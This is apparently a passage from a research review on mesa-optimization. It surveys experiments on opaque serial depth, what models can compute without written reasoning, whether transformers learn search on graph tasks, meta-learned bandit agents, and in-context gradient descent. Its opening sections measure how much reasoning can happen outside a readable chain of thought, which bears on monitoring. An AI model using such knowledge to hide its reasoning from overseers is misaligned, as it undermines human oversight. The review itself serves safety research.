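At Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the tokens from human-understandable data, and developers must not have added new tokens or made the model treat the old ones as another kind of data. The tokens still count as readable if ordinary training later makes the reasoning hard to follow. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token and an input of $S$ tokens, the depth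 is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

With 80 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, this gives $80 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 6{,}880$. Doubling the width adds 320, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and only slow growth over recent years. These figures count elementary operations, 86 per layer in the example, so a model could examine far fewer candidates in turn.

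A change of architecture could raise the depth much faster. If the same 80-layer model took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, its depth would be almost 7 million. Sometimes the count depends mainly on what people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes a block of text by revising it repeatedly. Its depth is at most 608,016 if the intermediate versions are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. (These bounds come from an automatic calculator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gave results about 28% above their hand calculations for Gemma 3.)

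Companies rarely publish the depth of their closed models. After people raised concerns about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company's frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

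### What models can do without written reasoning

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on the same permutation task that Merrill and Sabharwal used. Without written steps, a 2-layer network could track about 8 permutations, a 4-layer network about 30, and an 8-layer network about 110. Networks trained to write out each intermediate result solved every length tested, up to 128. Replacing those results with meaningless filler reduced accuracy from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing among 60 answers would give.

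They also erased the reasoning of open language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on two sets of math problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. On the easier set, MATH-500, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems.

Lack of depth may not explain all of this loss. When He and colleagues described the permutation task in words to Qwen3 models, the models scored at most 3% without written reasoning, even with only four permutations to combine. The small 2-layer network can easily combine four. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on variants that a shallow circuit can solve at any length, so they had apparently not learned to do in one pass what their depth would allow.

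Newer and larger models can do much more in one pass. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and 1,000 problems that required multiplying two four-digit numbers. The prompts included ten solved examples and instructions to answer immediately.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
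|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 69.6% |

Nested arithmetic requires several steps in a row, so GPT-5.5's score suggests that a forward pass can perform a useful amount of serial computation. The score isn't evidence of search, because arithmetic follows a fixed procedure and doesn't involve comparing candidates.

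Some models scored higher when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Filler gives the model more places to compute in parallel but no more serial depth, as He and colleagues point out. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model could use the space to explore several candidate answers, which would be a form of search, but they have no direct evidence. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when it couldn't receive any information from the question, so exploring candidate answers can't explain all of the benefit.

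It is also hard to make sure that a model is not reasoning in writing. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models they studied, written reasoning seemed to add 2.7 percentage points when they only requested a direct answer, but 16.0 when they forced one. Baherwani and colleagues usually forced a direct answer by writing its first word themselves. They could not do this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so those models' scores are less certain.

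### What training can reach

A network may have enough layers for a search procedure that training never finds. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if training can get to it through a series of changes that nearly all improve performance. They suspected that search might be hard to reach, because a half-built search may not improve performance. For example, a path finder that marks every cell correctly but traces the route back wrongly may move no better than at random, in which case its correct marks earn no extra reward.

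A simple calculation shows why small improvements might favor heuristics. Suppose a search needs four parts, which propose actions, predict their results, score them and select the best. Let the quality of each part run from 0 to 1, and let the benefit of the search be the product

$$B = q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4.$$

The gain from improving the first part is then proportional to $q_2 q_3 q_4$. If the other parts are at 0.1, this product is 0.001, and if they are at 0.9, it is 0.729. The reward gradient therefore favors improving the parts, but it is close to zero at the start. A heuristic that works on its own improves much sooner, and the better it gets, the less reward search can add.

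The obstacle is smaller if the parts of search are useful separately, because search could then develop gradually. A chess network that already judges positions well can play better by looking one move ahead, and a little better still by looking two ahead. A network may also have already learned to predict the results of actions for some other purpose.

Experiments show that training sometimes gets close to what the theory allows. Merrill and Sabharwal's trained networks needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the sequence, slightly more than the 4 in their shallowest construction. But on one of the easier variants of the permutation task, He and colleagues' networks reached only 25% accuracy at length 128 without written steps, although a shallow circuit can solve it perfectly. The result can also depend on the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for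 Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), networks learned a shortcut when too many training graphs had paths too long for the networks' depth.

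## Controlled experiments on when transformers learn to search graphs

Researchers can test how training data affects search by training networks of the same design on different data. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, using small transformers and a path-finding task. Each example lists the one-way links of a loop-free graph in random order and names a start node and a goal node. The network must output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

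An example's difficulty is its look-ahead, which is the length of the path from the start to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. Wrong branches matter because a network can rule one out as soon as it ends.

### Three sets of training graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained the same six-layer design on 883 million examples, with up to 41 nodes each, from one of three sets. In the naive set, nodes are linked at random. Any loop-free graph with at most four links into each node can appear, but the look-ahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. In the star set, several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the balanced set, every look-ahead from 1 to 20 is equally common.

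To make a balanced graph with a look-ahead of 8, the generator first builds a chain of eight links from the start to the goal. It then adds other chains of eight or nine links from the start, so branch length does not reveal which branch leads to the goal. Each node after the start still has exactly one link leading into it, and as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out for star graphs, one can then follow the only path back from the goal without comparing branches. The generator therefore adds extra nodes with up to three links in each direction, and a chain that leads into the start. Finally, it shuffles the labels so that they carry no information about the graph's shape.

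The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on new graphs from all three sets. The one trained on naive graphs often failed at a look-ahead of 5, although it had seen some examples that hard. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. So hard graphs had to be common in the training set, and shortcuts had to fail on them.

Even networks trained on the balanced set did not learn a fully general method. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network only on look-aheads up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

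### Path merging

To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and input labels and traced which information each attention step used. They found an algorithm they call path merging. For each node in the graph, the network keeps a set of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, the network expands all these sets in parallel, adding to each one the set of a node on its boundary.

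Suppose a graph has two branches, S→A→B→C→D→G and S→P→Q→R→T→U, where S is the start and G is the goal. If every merge is as large as possible, some of the sets grow as follows.

| After layer | A's set | C's set | P's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | P, Q |
| 2 | A, B, C | C, D, G | P, Q, R |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, G | C, D, G | P, Q, R, T, U |

At layer 2, A absorbs B's set, which contains B and C. At layer 3, A absorbs C's set, which by then includes G. The distance A's set covers doubles with each layer, from one step to two to four. A's set now contains the goal and P's does not, so a later layer can select A.

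Saparov and colleagues found that path merging accounted for the network's answer on almost all of the graphs they examined, and they did not find path merging in an untrained network. But the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. Six layers were more than enough for a look-ahead of 12, so training had not rewarded the largest possible merges. This probably explains why the network could go only two steps further.

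Larger graphs were harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but network size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. Networks that could write out a search step by step needed fewer layers, but larger graphs still took longer to learn. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently.

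### How graphs that are too hard teach a shortcut

Ye and colleagues studied a related task, deciding which pairs of nodes are connected when links work in both directions. Their main result is a proof that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the length of the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes. With non-negative weights, it fails on some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$.

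The number 3 comes from the form of attention in their network,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h W h^\top)\,h,$$

which contains the activations $h$ three times. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked or are the same node. In the simplest case, where $h = A$ and $W$ is the identity matrix, the layer computes a multiple of $A^3$. An entry of $A^3$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are within three steps of each other. The next layer can cube this result to cover nine steps, and a third can cover 27.

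Training can also strengthen a different part of $W$, a multiple of the all-ones matrix $J$. Its contribution to the attention scores is

$$(A J A)_{ij} = d_i d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is node $i$'s number of links (counting one to itself). This shortcut predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many links. It often works on random graphs, but it ignores where the links lead.

Early in training, both the algorithm and the shortcut grow stronger because both help with easy pairs. After that, the training data determines which one dominates. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected graphs within the $3^L$ limit strengthen the algorithm, which can get every pair right. But if two connected nodes are too far apart, the algorithm gives them a score of zero and only the shortcut can raise it, so a large share of such graphs strengthens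 the shortcut.

Ye and colleagues saw the same failure in ordinary two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on random graphs of 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of a link between any two, and counted a graph as correct only if the network got every pair right. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They scored close to zero on two separate chains of ten nodes, and on two separate groups of ten nodes with every node linked to all the others in its group. Lack of depth did not explain the failure on the chains, because two layers can handle their diameter of nine. Neither adding layers nor searching extensively over training settings solved the problem.

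When trained only on graphs with a diameter of nine or less, the same design solved the two chains and did better on the two fully linked groups. But training graphs can also be too easy. One-layer networks, whose limit is three, failed to generalize to longer chains when trained only on diameters up to two. They struggled to learn the algorithm when the training set included diameters of four. They did best with a cutoff of three, though a few graphs beyond that limit did no harm.

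### Running the algorithm for longer

A looped transformer can repeat its block more often after training, but this doesn't necessarily remove the depth limit. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a block with three loops on graphs made of four-node chains. With six loops it correctly solved 16-node chains, but it failed with fewer or more loops.

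In their simplified model, the output after $t$ loops is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

Here $P$ spreads information along the links, so each loop triples the distance covered. $E$ treats all nodes as equally connected. If three loops leave some error on the training graphs, training compensates by setting $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which mixes in a little of $E$. Suppose the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99 after three loops. It then falls to 0.75 after six loops and 0.08 after eight, so the network starts to treat all nodes as connected. A small bias toward the shortcut that is barely noticeable in training makes the network fail when it runs for more loops. Training with more loops reduced this bias.

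### When harder and more varied data helps

These experiments complicate the argument that harder and more varied tasks favor search. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, search contributes the same number of bits in every instance. But search contributes much less on graphs beyond a network's limit, so adding many of them makes the data harder and more varied but favors the shortcut. Difficulty also depends on the network. A connected graph of diameter 12 strengthens the shortcut in a two-layer network but can strengthen the algorithm in a three-layer one.

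The experiments do support a narrower version of the argument. Search has an advantage on examples where heuristics fail and the network can search far enough. Varied data helps if it contains many such examples.

The training graphs may not need to vary in shape. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer that writes out a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible and then backs up to try another. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training on relabeled copies of a single graph can teach the transformer to take valid steps on every graph with the same number of nodes. In their experiment, it eventually chose correctly at all 64,325 test steps, taken from 300 random graphs. However, they had fixed the first layer and much of the second before training, which left few ways for the transformer to learn a shortcut. An ordinary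 network would have far more freedom to memorize the one graph it saw.

### Look-ahead and the density of feedback

Saparov's balanced set mixes short and long look-aheads, so a network can learn to search two steps before it has to search ten. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) regard this as a hidden curriculum. They removed it by training each network on star graphs with branches of a single length and grading only its choice of branch, so that a partly learned method got no credit.

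An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to handle branches of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o handled up to five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could only prompt with solved examples, managed seven with its written reasoning turned off. Models fine-tuned directly on six-step branches still guessed at random, but models trained on five-step branches did better than chance on branches of up to eight steps. This is direct evidence for the concern that a network may be able to represent a search procedure that training can't find.

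Xu and colleagues then trained models to write out the path from the goal back to the start, so that every step received feedback. The models solved 20-step branches after only 20 training updates.

More feedback does not always help, though. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), networks had to output the whole correct branch of a star graph. If the branch has four nodes after the start, the network must trace the branch to choose the first one. But training supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the network can find each of the other three by looking up a single link. Once it learns this lookup, only one of the four answers still trains it to choose a branch. Frydenlund made the task learnable by hiding some of the earlier nodes, which forced the network to trace several links at once. Larger graphs were still harder.

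Changing the training objective to cover tokens further ahead can have a similar effect. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives, including predicting just the next token and predicting the next few tokens separately, on a star graph with five branches of length five. Only the network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

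Feedback on intermediate steps seems to help when those steps are part of the search, and to hurt when a simpler rule can produce them. This fits the argument that training builds search more easily if the parts of the search are useful on their own. But star graphs are a weak test of search. Xu's small transformer concentrated its attention on the path from the goal back to the start, which suggests that it followed that path rather than comparing branches. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they varied the density of feedback but not of reward.

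### Regularization

If simplicity favors general methods, a penalty on large weights might favor them too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested this on a task that requires combining two rules. Each of eight symbols stands for a fixed rearrangement of 16 items. The network receives an item and two symbols and has to apply both rearrangements in turn. Training covers 45 of the 64 possible pairs, and the test uses the other 19.

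Without weight decay, the small transformers memorized the training pairs and got 13% to 17% of the test examples right. With a moderate amount they reached up to 90%, but too much usually reduced their accuracy to chance. Applying weight decay only during a quarter of training, in the middle, worked about as well as applying it throughout. Applying the same total amount at the very start had almost no effect.

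This pattern did not carry over to other tasks. In modular arithmetic, Ali found that constant weight decay worked better than weight decay applied for a limited period, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that a network generalized perfectly on modular addition with no weight decay. In language models, *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that weight decay made performance deteriorate sooner on texts longer than those in training, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped. Regularization can affect whether a network learns a general rule, but these experiments did not involve choosing among candidate plans. No one has yet tested whether regularization favors search over an equally general heuristic.

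### Whether path finding is optimization

Ye's networks fill in a table of which nodes are connected. Even when they learn the correct algorithm, they don't search among candidates, because filling in the table involves no choice.

Saparov's networks come closer, because they choose among candidates (the start's neighbors) using a criterion (whether a neighbor's reachable set contains the goal). But the criterion is only a yes-or-no test, and any path to the goal counts as correct. The same is true of the deeper networks that Ma and Sojoudi designed by hand. With ten layers, such a network can check for a goal up to 129 steps away, but it moves to the first neighbor that passes, even if another is closer to the goal. These systems satisfy the mechanistic definition of an optimizer only minimally.

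A network can find even the shortest path without exploring routes, although this requires a finer criterion. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on graphs of up to ten nodes, and one gave shortest paths on 99.42% of test cases. Its first layer placed the links in a space where distance roughly matched distance in the graph, and the network repeatedly moved to the link closest to the goal in that space. The researchers found no sign of the standard path-finding algorithms. When they wrote the network's method as an ordinary program, it scored 99.32%. The program compares options one step ahead using a learned estimate of distance, so it falls between a heuristic and a search.

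Tests on new graphs may not reveal such differences. *MINAR* (2026) examined a graph neural network trained to compute both shortest distances and reachability. The network computed reachability by checking whether its distance estimate was below a cutoff, and even a large test set of unfamiliar graphs did not reveal this.

The toy tasks also leave out most of what would make a learned optimizer dangerous. The researchers supply the complete graph, so the network does not have to learn what its actions lead to. They name the goal in every example and shuffle the labels, so no feature like the green arrow in the maze example consistently marks the goal, and the network has little opportunity to learn a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. The researchers also deliberately removed shortcuts, which are common in ordinary training data, so the experiments can't show how often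 ordinary training favors search.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained small transformers on mazes to study mesa-optimization. In *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, they proposed a more demanding test, in which they would look for an internal representation of the goal, change it to a different location, and see whether the network then found its way there. They expected search and heuristics to form a continuum. For instance, a network might search over whole corridors that it had learned to treat as single steps.

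## Meta-learning experiments that train networks to be learners

In meta-learning experiments, researchers hide part of each task and the network has to discover it while performing the task, whereas in the graph experiments the input contained everything the network needed to find a path. After training on many related tasks, the network is tested on new ones with its weights frozen, so any improvement during a task must come from changes in its activations.

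### Learning with frozen weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks that receive their last action and its reward as inputs. The network's memory carries over from step to step within a task, and the experimenters clear it before the next task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly favors exploring early, because what the network learns about a task raises its later rewards.

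One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is a slot machine, or bandit, with 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The best arm is chosen at random for each machine. Arm 11 pays a tenth of the best arm's number, so if the trained network meets a machine where arm 7 is best, arm 11 pays 0.7.

1. The network's memory is blank. It pulls arm 11 and receives 0.7.
2. The inputs "arm 11" and "0.7" change its activations. It pulls arm 7 and receives 5.
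3. It pulls arm 7 three more times, for a total of 20.7.

On the next machine, arm 11 might pay 0.3, and the network would then pull arm 3, even though its weights haven't changed. The first pull gives up some immediate reward, because arm 11 pays 0.55 on average and a random choice among the other ten pays 1.4. But this strategy earns an average of 20.55 per machine, compared with 11 for an agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the best.

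The network adapts to each machine and even gives up immediate reward for information, but a two-step heuristic would do the same by pulling arm 11 and then pulling the arm whose number is ten times the reward it gave.

Duan and colleagues tested machines whose arms carry no information about each other, so no such shortcut exists. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method from decision theory that scores each arm by its record so far. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. The same kind of network matched the index when they trained it to copy the index's choices, so it could represent a better learner than reinforcement learning had produced.

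The learned procedures also depend on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always summed to one, and others on bandits with independent arms. Each group did better than the other on the kind of bandit it was trained on.

### A test for planning

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a network trained with a model-free method would behave as if it planned. They gave it the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-based from model-free behavior. In their version, action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent has to find out which state gives rewards more often.

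Suppose the agent chooses action 2, lands in state A by an unlikely chance and receives a reward. A model-free learner credits the action and repeats it. A model-based learner credits state A and switches to action 1, which leads there more often. If A is the better state, action 1 pays off 70% of the time and action 2 only 30%. The test therefore looks at whether the agent repeats its last action, here action 2:

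| Action 2 led to | Reward | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B (common) | Yes | Repeats | Repeats |
| State B (common) | No | Switches | Switches |
| State A (rare) | Yes | Repeats | Switches |
| State A (rare) | No | Switches | Repeats |

The trained network showed the model-based pattern. But a fixed rule produces the same choices: take action 1 after a reward in A or no reward in B, and action 2 otherwise. The rule works without looking ahead because the link between actions and states never changed during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was model-free, with a representation of the state that made it look model-based. They thought more varied tasks might produce real planning, and cited earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came close to a standard planning algorithm.

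In 2018 Wang and colleagues used these results to develop a theory of the brain in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists model-based behavior on the two-step task among the findings that their network reproduced. The same ambiguity applies to that finding.

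### Comparison with Bayes-optimal agents

A Bayes-optimal agent knows how common each possible task is, updates on what it observes and then does whatever is best on average given the result. If a coin's bias could equally well be anything, such an agent only has to count. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, it predicts heads with probability

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2},$$

which is 3/5 after heads, tails, heads.

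*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs.

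Translating the recurrent network's states into Bayes-optimal ones worked well, but translating in the other direction often did not, probably because the recurrent network stores more than it needs. The Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and a translation can't map one state to two. The states of untrained networks often matched about as closely as those of trained ones, so the match in outputs is better evidence than the match in states.

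These results suggest that the networks track the right statistics, but they aren't evidence of search, because even a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need to search at run time. In the bandit tasks, it can count wins and losses and look up precomputed Gittins indices, which is a form of amortized optimization.

### The dispute over spontaneous emergence

Matt Botvinick, a coauthor of Wang's papers and director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that the researchers had started with one learning algorithm and that another "emerges, out of, like out of thin air". According to the forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the researchers concluded that this requires only a system with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its weights, and a series of similar tasks. One reader called the result evidence that mesa-optimization is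 likely and hard to avoid, but became less sure after reading the objections.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If an agent can't see which arm is best, any policy that earns a high reward has to depend on what the agent has observed so far. Shah agreed that such a policy could be called a learning algorithm. But he argued that anyone who knew the theory should already have expected one, so observing it was no reason to think mesa-optimization more likely.

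Hubinger agreed that the result was not new and added that it wasn't evidence about the networks' internal structure, which is what mesa-optimization is about. Another commenter gave the example of a task where the agent chooses between images. The agent could simply pick the image with the best recent rewards 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Someone replied that this rule is suboptimal and that the networks seem to track the statistics a Bayes-optimal agent would use. Mikulik's results support that reply, but they don't answer Hubinger's objection, because an agent can track those statistics and still use a table to choose.

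Shah and Hubinger seem right about these experiments. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had called meta-learning the closest existing work to mesa-optimization, but a system can be close to mesa-optimization without being evidence that training tends to produce optimizers. If a task requires learning, every network that does well on it will learn, so its learning is no evidence of which solutions training favors. It would be more informative to know how the network learns when several methods would work, or to find a network that learned a more general method than its training tasks required.

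### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers can also learn from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that they do it by running gradient descent in the forward pass. The simplest case is linear regression. The input contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each label is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ for some hidden $w$, and the network has to predict the label of a new point $x_q$. A learner can measure the error of a guess $w$ as

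$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction is

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \sum_i \eta\, y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer multiplies a query by a key from each position and uses the results to weight a sum of values. Standard attention first rescales the weights with a function called softmax, but linear attention does not. If the query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $\eta y_i$, the output of linear attention is exactly the sum above.

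Suppose the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the new point is 3 and $\eta = 0.1$. Gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$ and predicts 3. Attention also gives $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. But the layer can subtract its own predictions from the labels, which leaves 1 and 2, and the next layer can use these as labels for another step. The prediction rises to 4.5 after the second layer and 5.25 after the third, and approaches 6 as more layers are added.

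When von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on such problems, the weights matched this construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no such layer can do better on the task. Training therefore found the optimum, but because the layer had no equally good alternative, the result doesn't show whether training favors optimization.

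Deeper networks have more freedom, such as the sequence-predicting transformers in the 2023 paper on mesa-optimization by von Oswald and colleagues. In the simplest sequences, each item $s_{t+1}$ is a hidden matrix times the previous item $s_t$, plus noise, and every sequence has a new matrix. The researchers claim that the transformer builds its own objective and then minimizes it. The first layer pairs each item with the one before, which produces a set of examples, and later layers adjust an internal model $\Phi$ to reduce

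$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2.$$

In a seven-layer transformer, prediction error fell over a sequence almost exactly as it did with seven steps of an improved form of gradient descent. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the match more impressive. Probes also predicted the next item more accurately from deeper layers, as expected if each layer improved the prediction. However, a different algorithm with the same accuracy would produce the same error curve, and probes don't show whether the network uses the information they detect.

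The main rival explanation is the induction head, a circuit that finds earlier items similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Induction heads need the same pairing step, so the pairing doesn't favor either explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues give two arguments against induction heads in their networks. First, retrieving the closest match requires strongly nonlinear attention, but the later layers behaved almost linearly when items had many dimensions. Second, retrieval becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, while least-squares linear regression, which they believe the transformers approximate, is barely affected.

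That argument is reasonable for these sequences, but it may not carry over to text. A workshop abstract by von Oswald and colleagues suggested that transformers generally perform well because of "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". The full paper limits its conclusions to the synthetic settings. Even there, the outcome depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first items of the training sequences meet a certain condition. The trained network recovers the process that generated the sequences only under a stronger condition, so training can produce an optimizer that gives the wrong answer.

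A network that improves $\Phi$ over several layers can reasonably be called an optimizer under the 2019 definition, which counts gradient descent. The argument is weaker for a network that takes only one step, because it applies a formula without evaluating the error of any candidate. In both cases the candidates are models of the input, not actions.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built an optimizer into a language model by hand. Each mesa layer runs an equation solver to find the linear map that best fits the keys and values so far. Training sets the keys and values, and with them the problem that each layer solves, but the designers supplied the solver. With up to a billion parameters, these models predicted text about as well on average as comparable transformers. They did better on early tokens and worse on later ones, and in tests of recalling information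 from the input the largest scored 42% to the transformer's 52%. The solver also adds computation at run time, although a stopping rule cut it from 30 iterations to about nine without hurting the predictions. MesaNet shows that solving small optimization problems is useful for predicting text. Whether ordinary transformers learn to do so on text is a separate question.

### How many tasks it takes

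A network trained on a limited set of tasks could memorize them and work out which one it is facing, instead of learning a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured when transformers stop doing this. They used noisy linear regression in eight dimensions with up to 16 examples per input, and drew every training input from one of $M$ fixed tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$.

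The best possible predictor for the training tasks remembers all $M$ of them. It gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far,

$$p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and predicts with the weighted average. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which allows for any $w$ and uses the one that minimizes

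$$\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the switch by giving the network more training examples from the same tasks, which made it more like the memorizing predictor when the number of tasks $M$ was below a threshold and more like ridge regression when $M$ was above it. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer transformer and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one.

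Shah's objection does not apply to this result. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks almost optimally although nothing in training required it to, and it did slightly worse on its training tasks than it would have by memorizing them. So training can produce a more general learner than its tasks require. One explanation is that the general solution is simpler, since remembering 16,384 tasks takes about 131,000 numbers, while ridge regression uses the same formula for every task. Consistent with this, weight decay lowered the threshold and enlarging the small transformer raised it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes related theoretical work that uses complexity minimization to predict how quickly error falls as the number of tasks grows. It also cautions that the evidence covers narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

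*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later found the same kind of switch consistently across several settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns. But the number of tasks needed varies greatly. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), theory for a simplified model predicts the switch when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions, which would be eight tasks in Raventós's setup. The paper also found that the switch persists when the training tasks have structure, and that the number of tasks at which it occurs doesn't depend on the test tasks.

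The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction and trains transformers only on directions within some angle of a chosen pole. The transformers began to succeed on tasks near the opposite pole once that angle reached about 120 degrees out of 180, regardless of the number of dimensions. Task diversity may also affect how fast a network learns. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) studies this in linear attention, building on the hypothesis that training on several tasks with a common structure makes that structure easier to find.

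These thresholds resemble the switch in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, where enough diversity makes general search worth more than tuning for particular cases. However, the networks in these experiments switch from remembered tasks to a general method, which differs from switching from heuristics to search. The general method, ridge regression, has an exact formula that doesn't require comparing candidates, whereas the memorizing predictor scores a list of them.

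## Planning found inside Sokoban and chess networks

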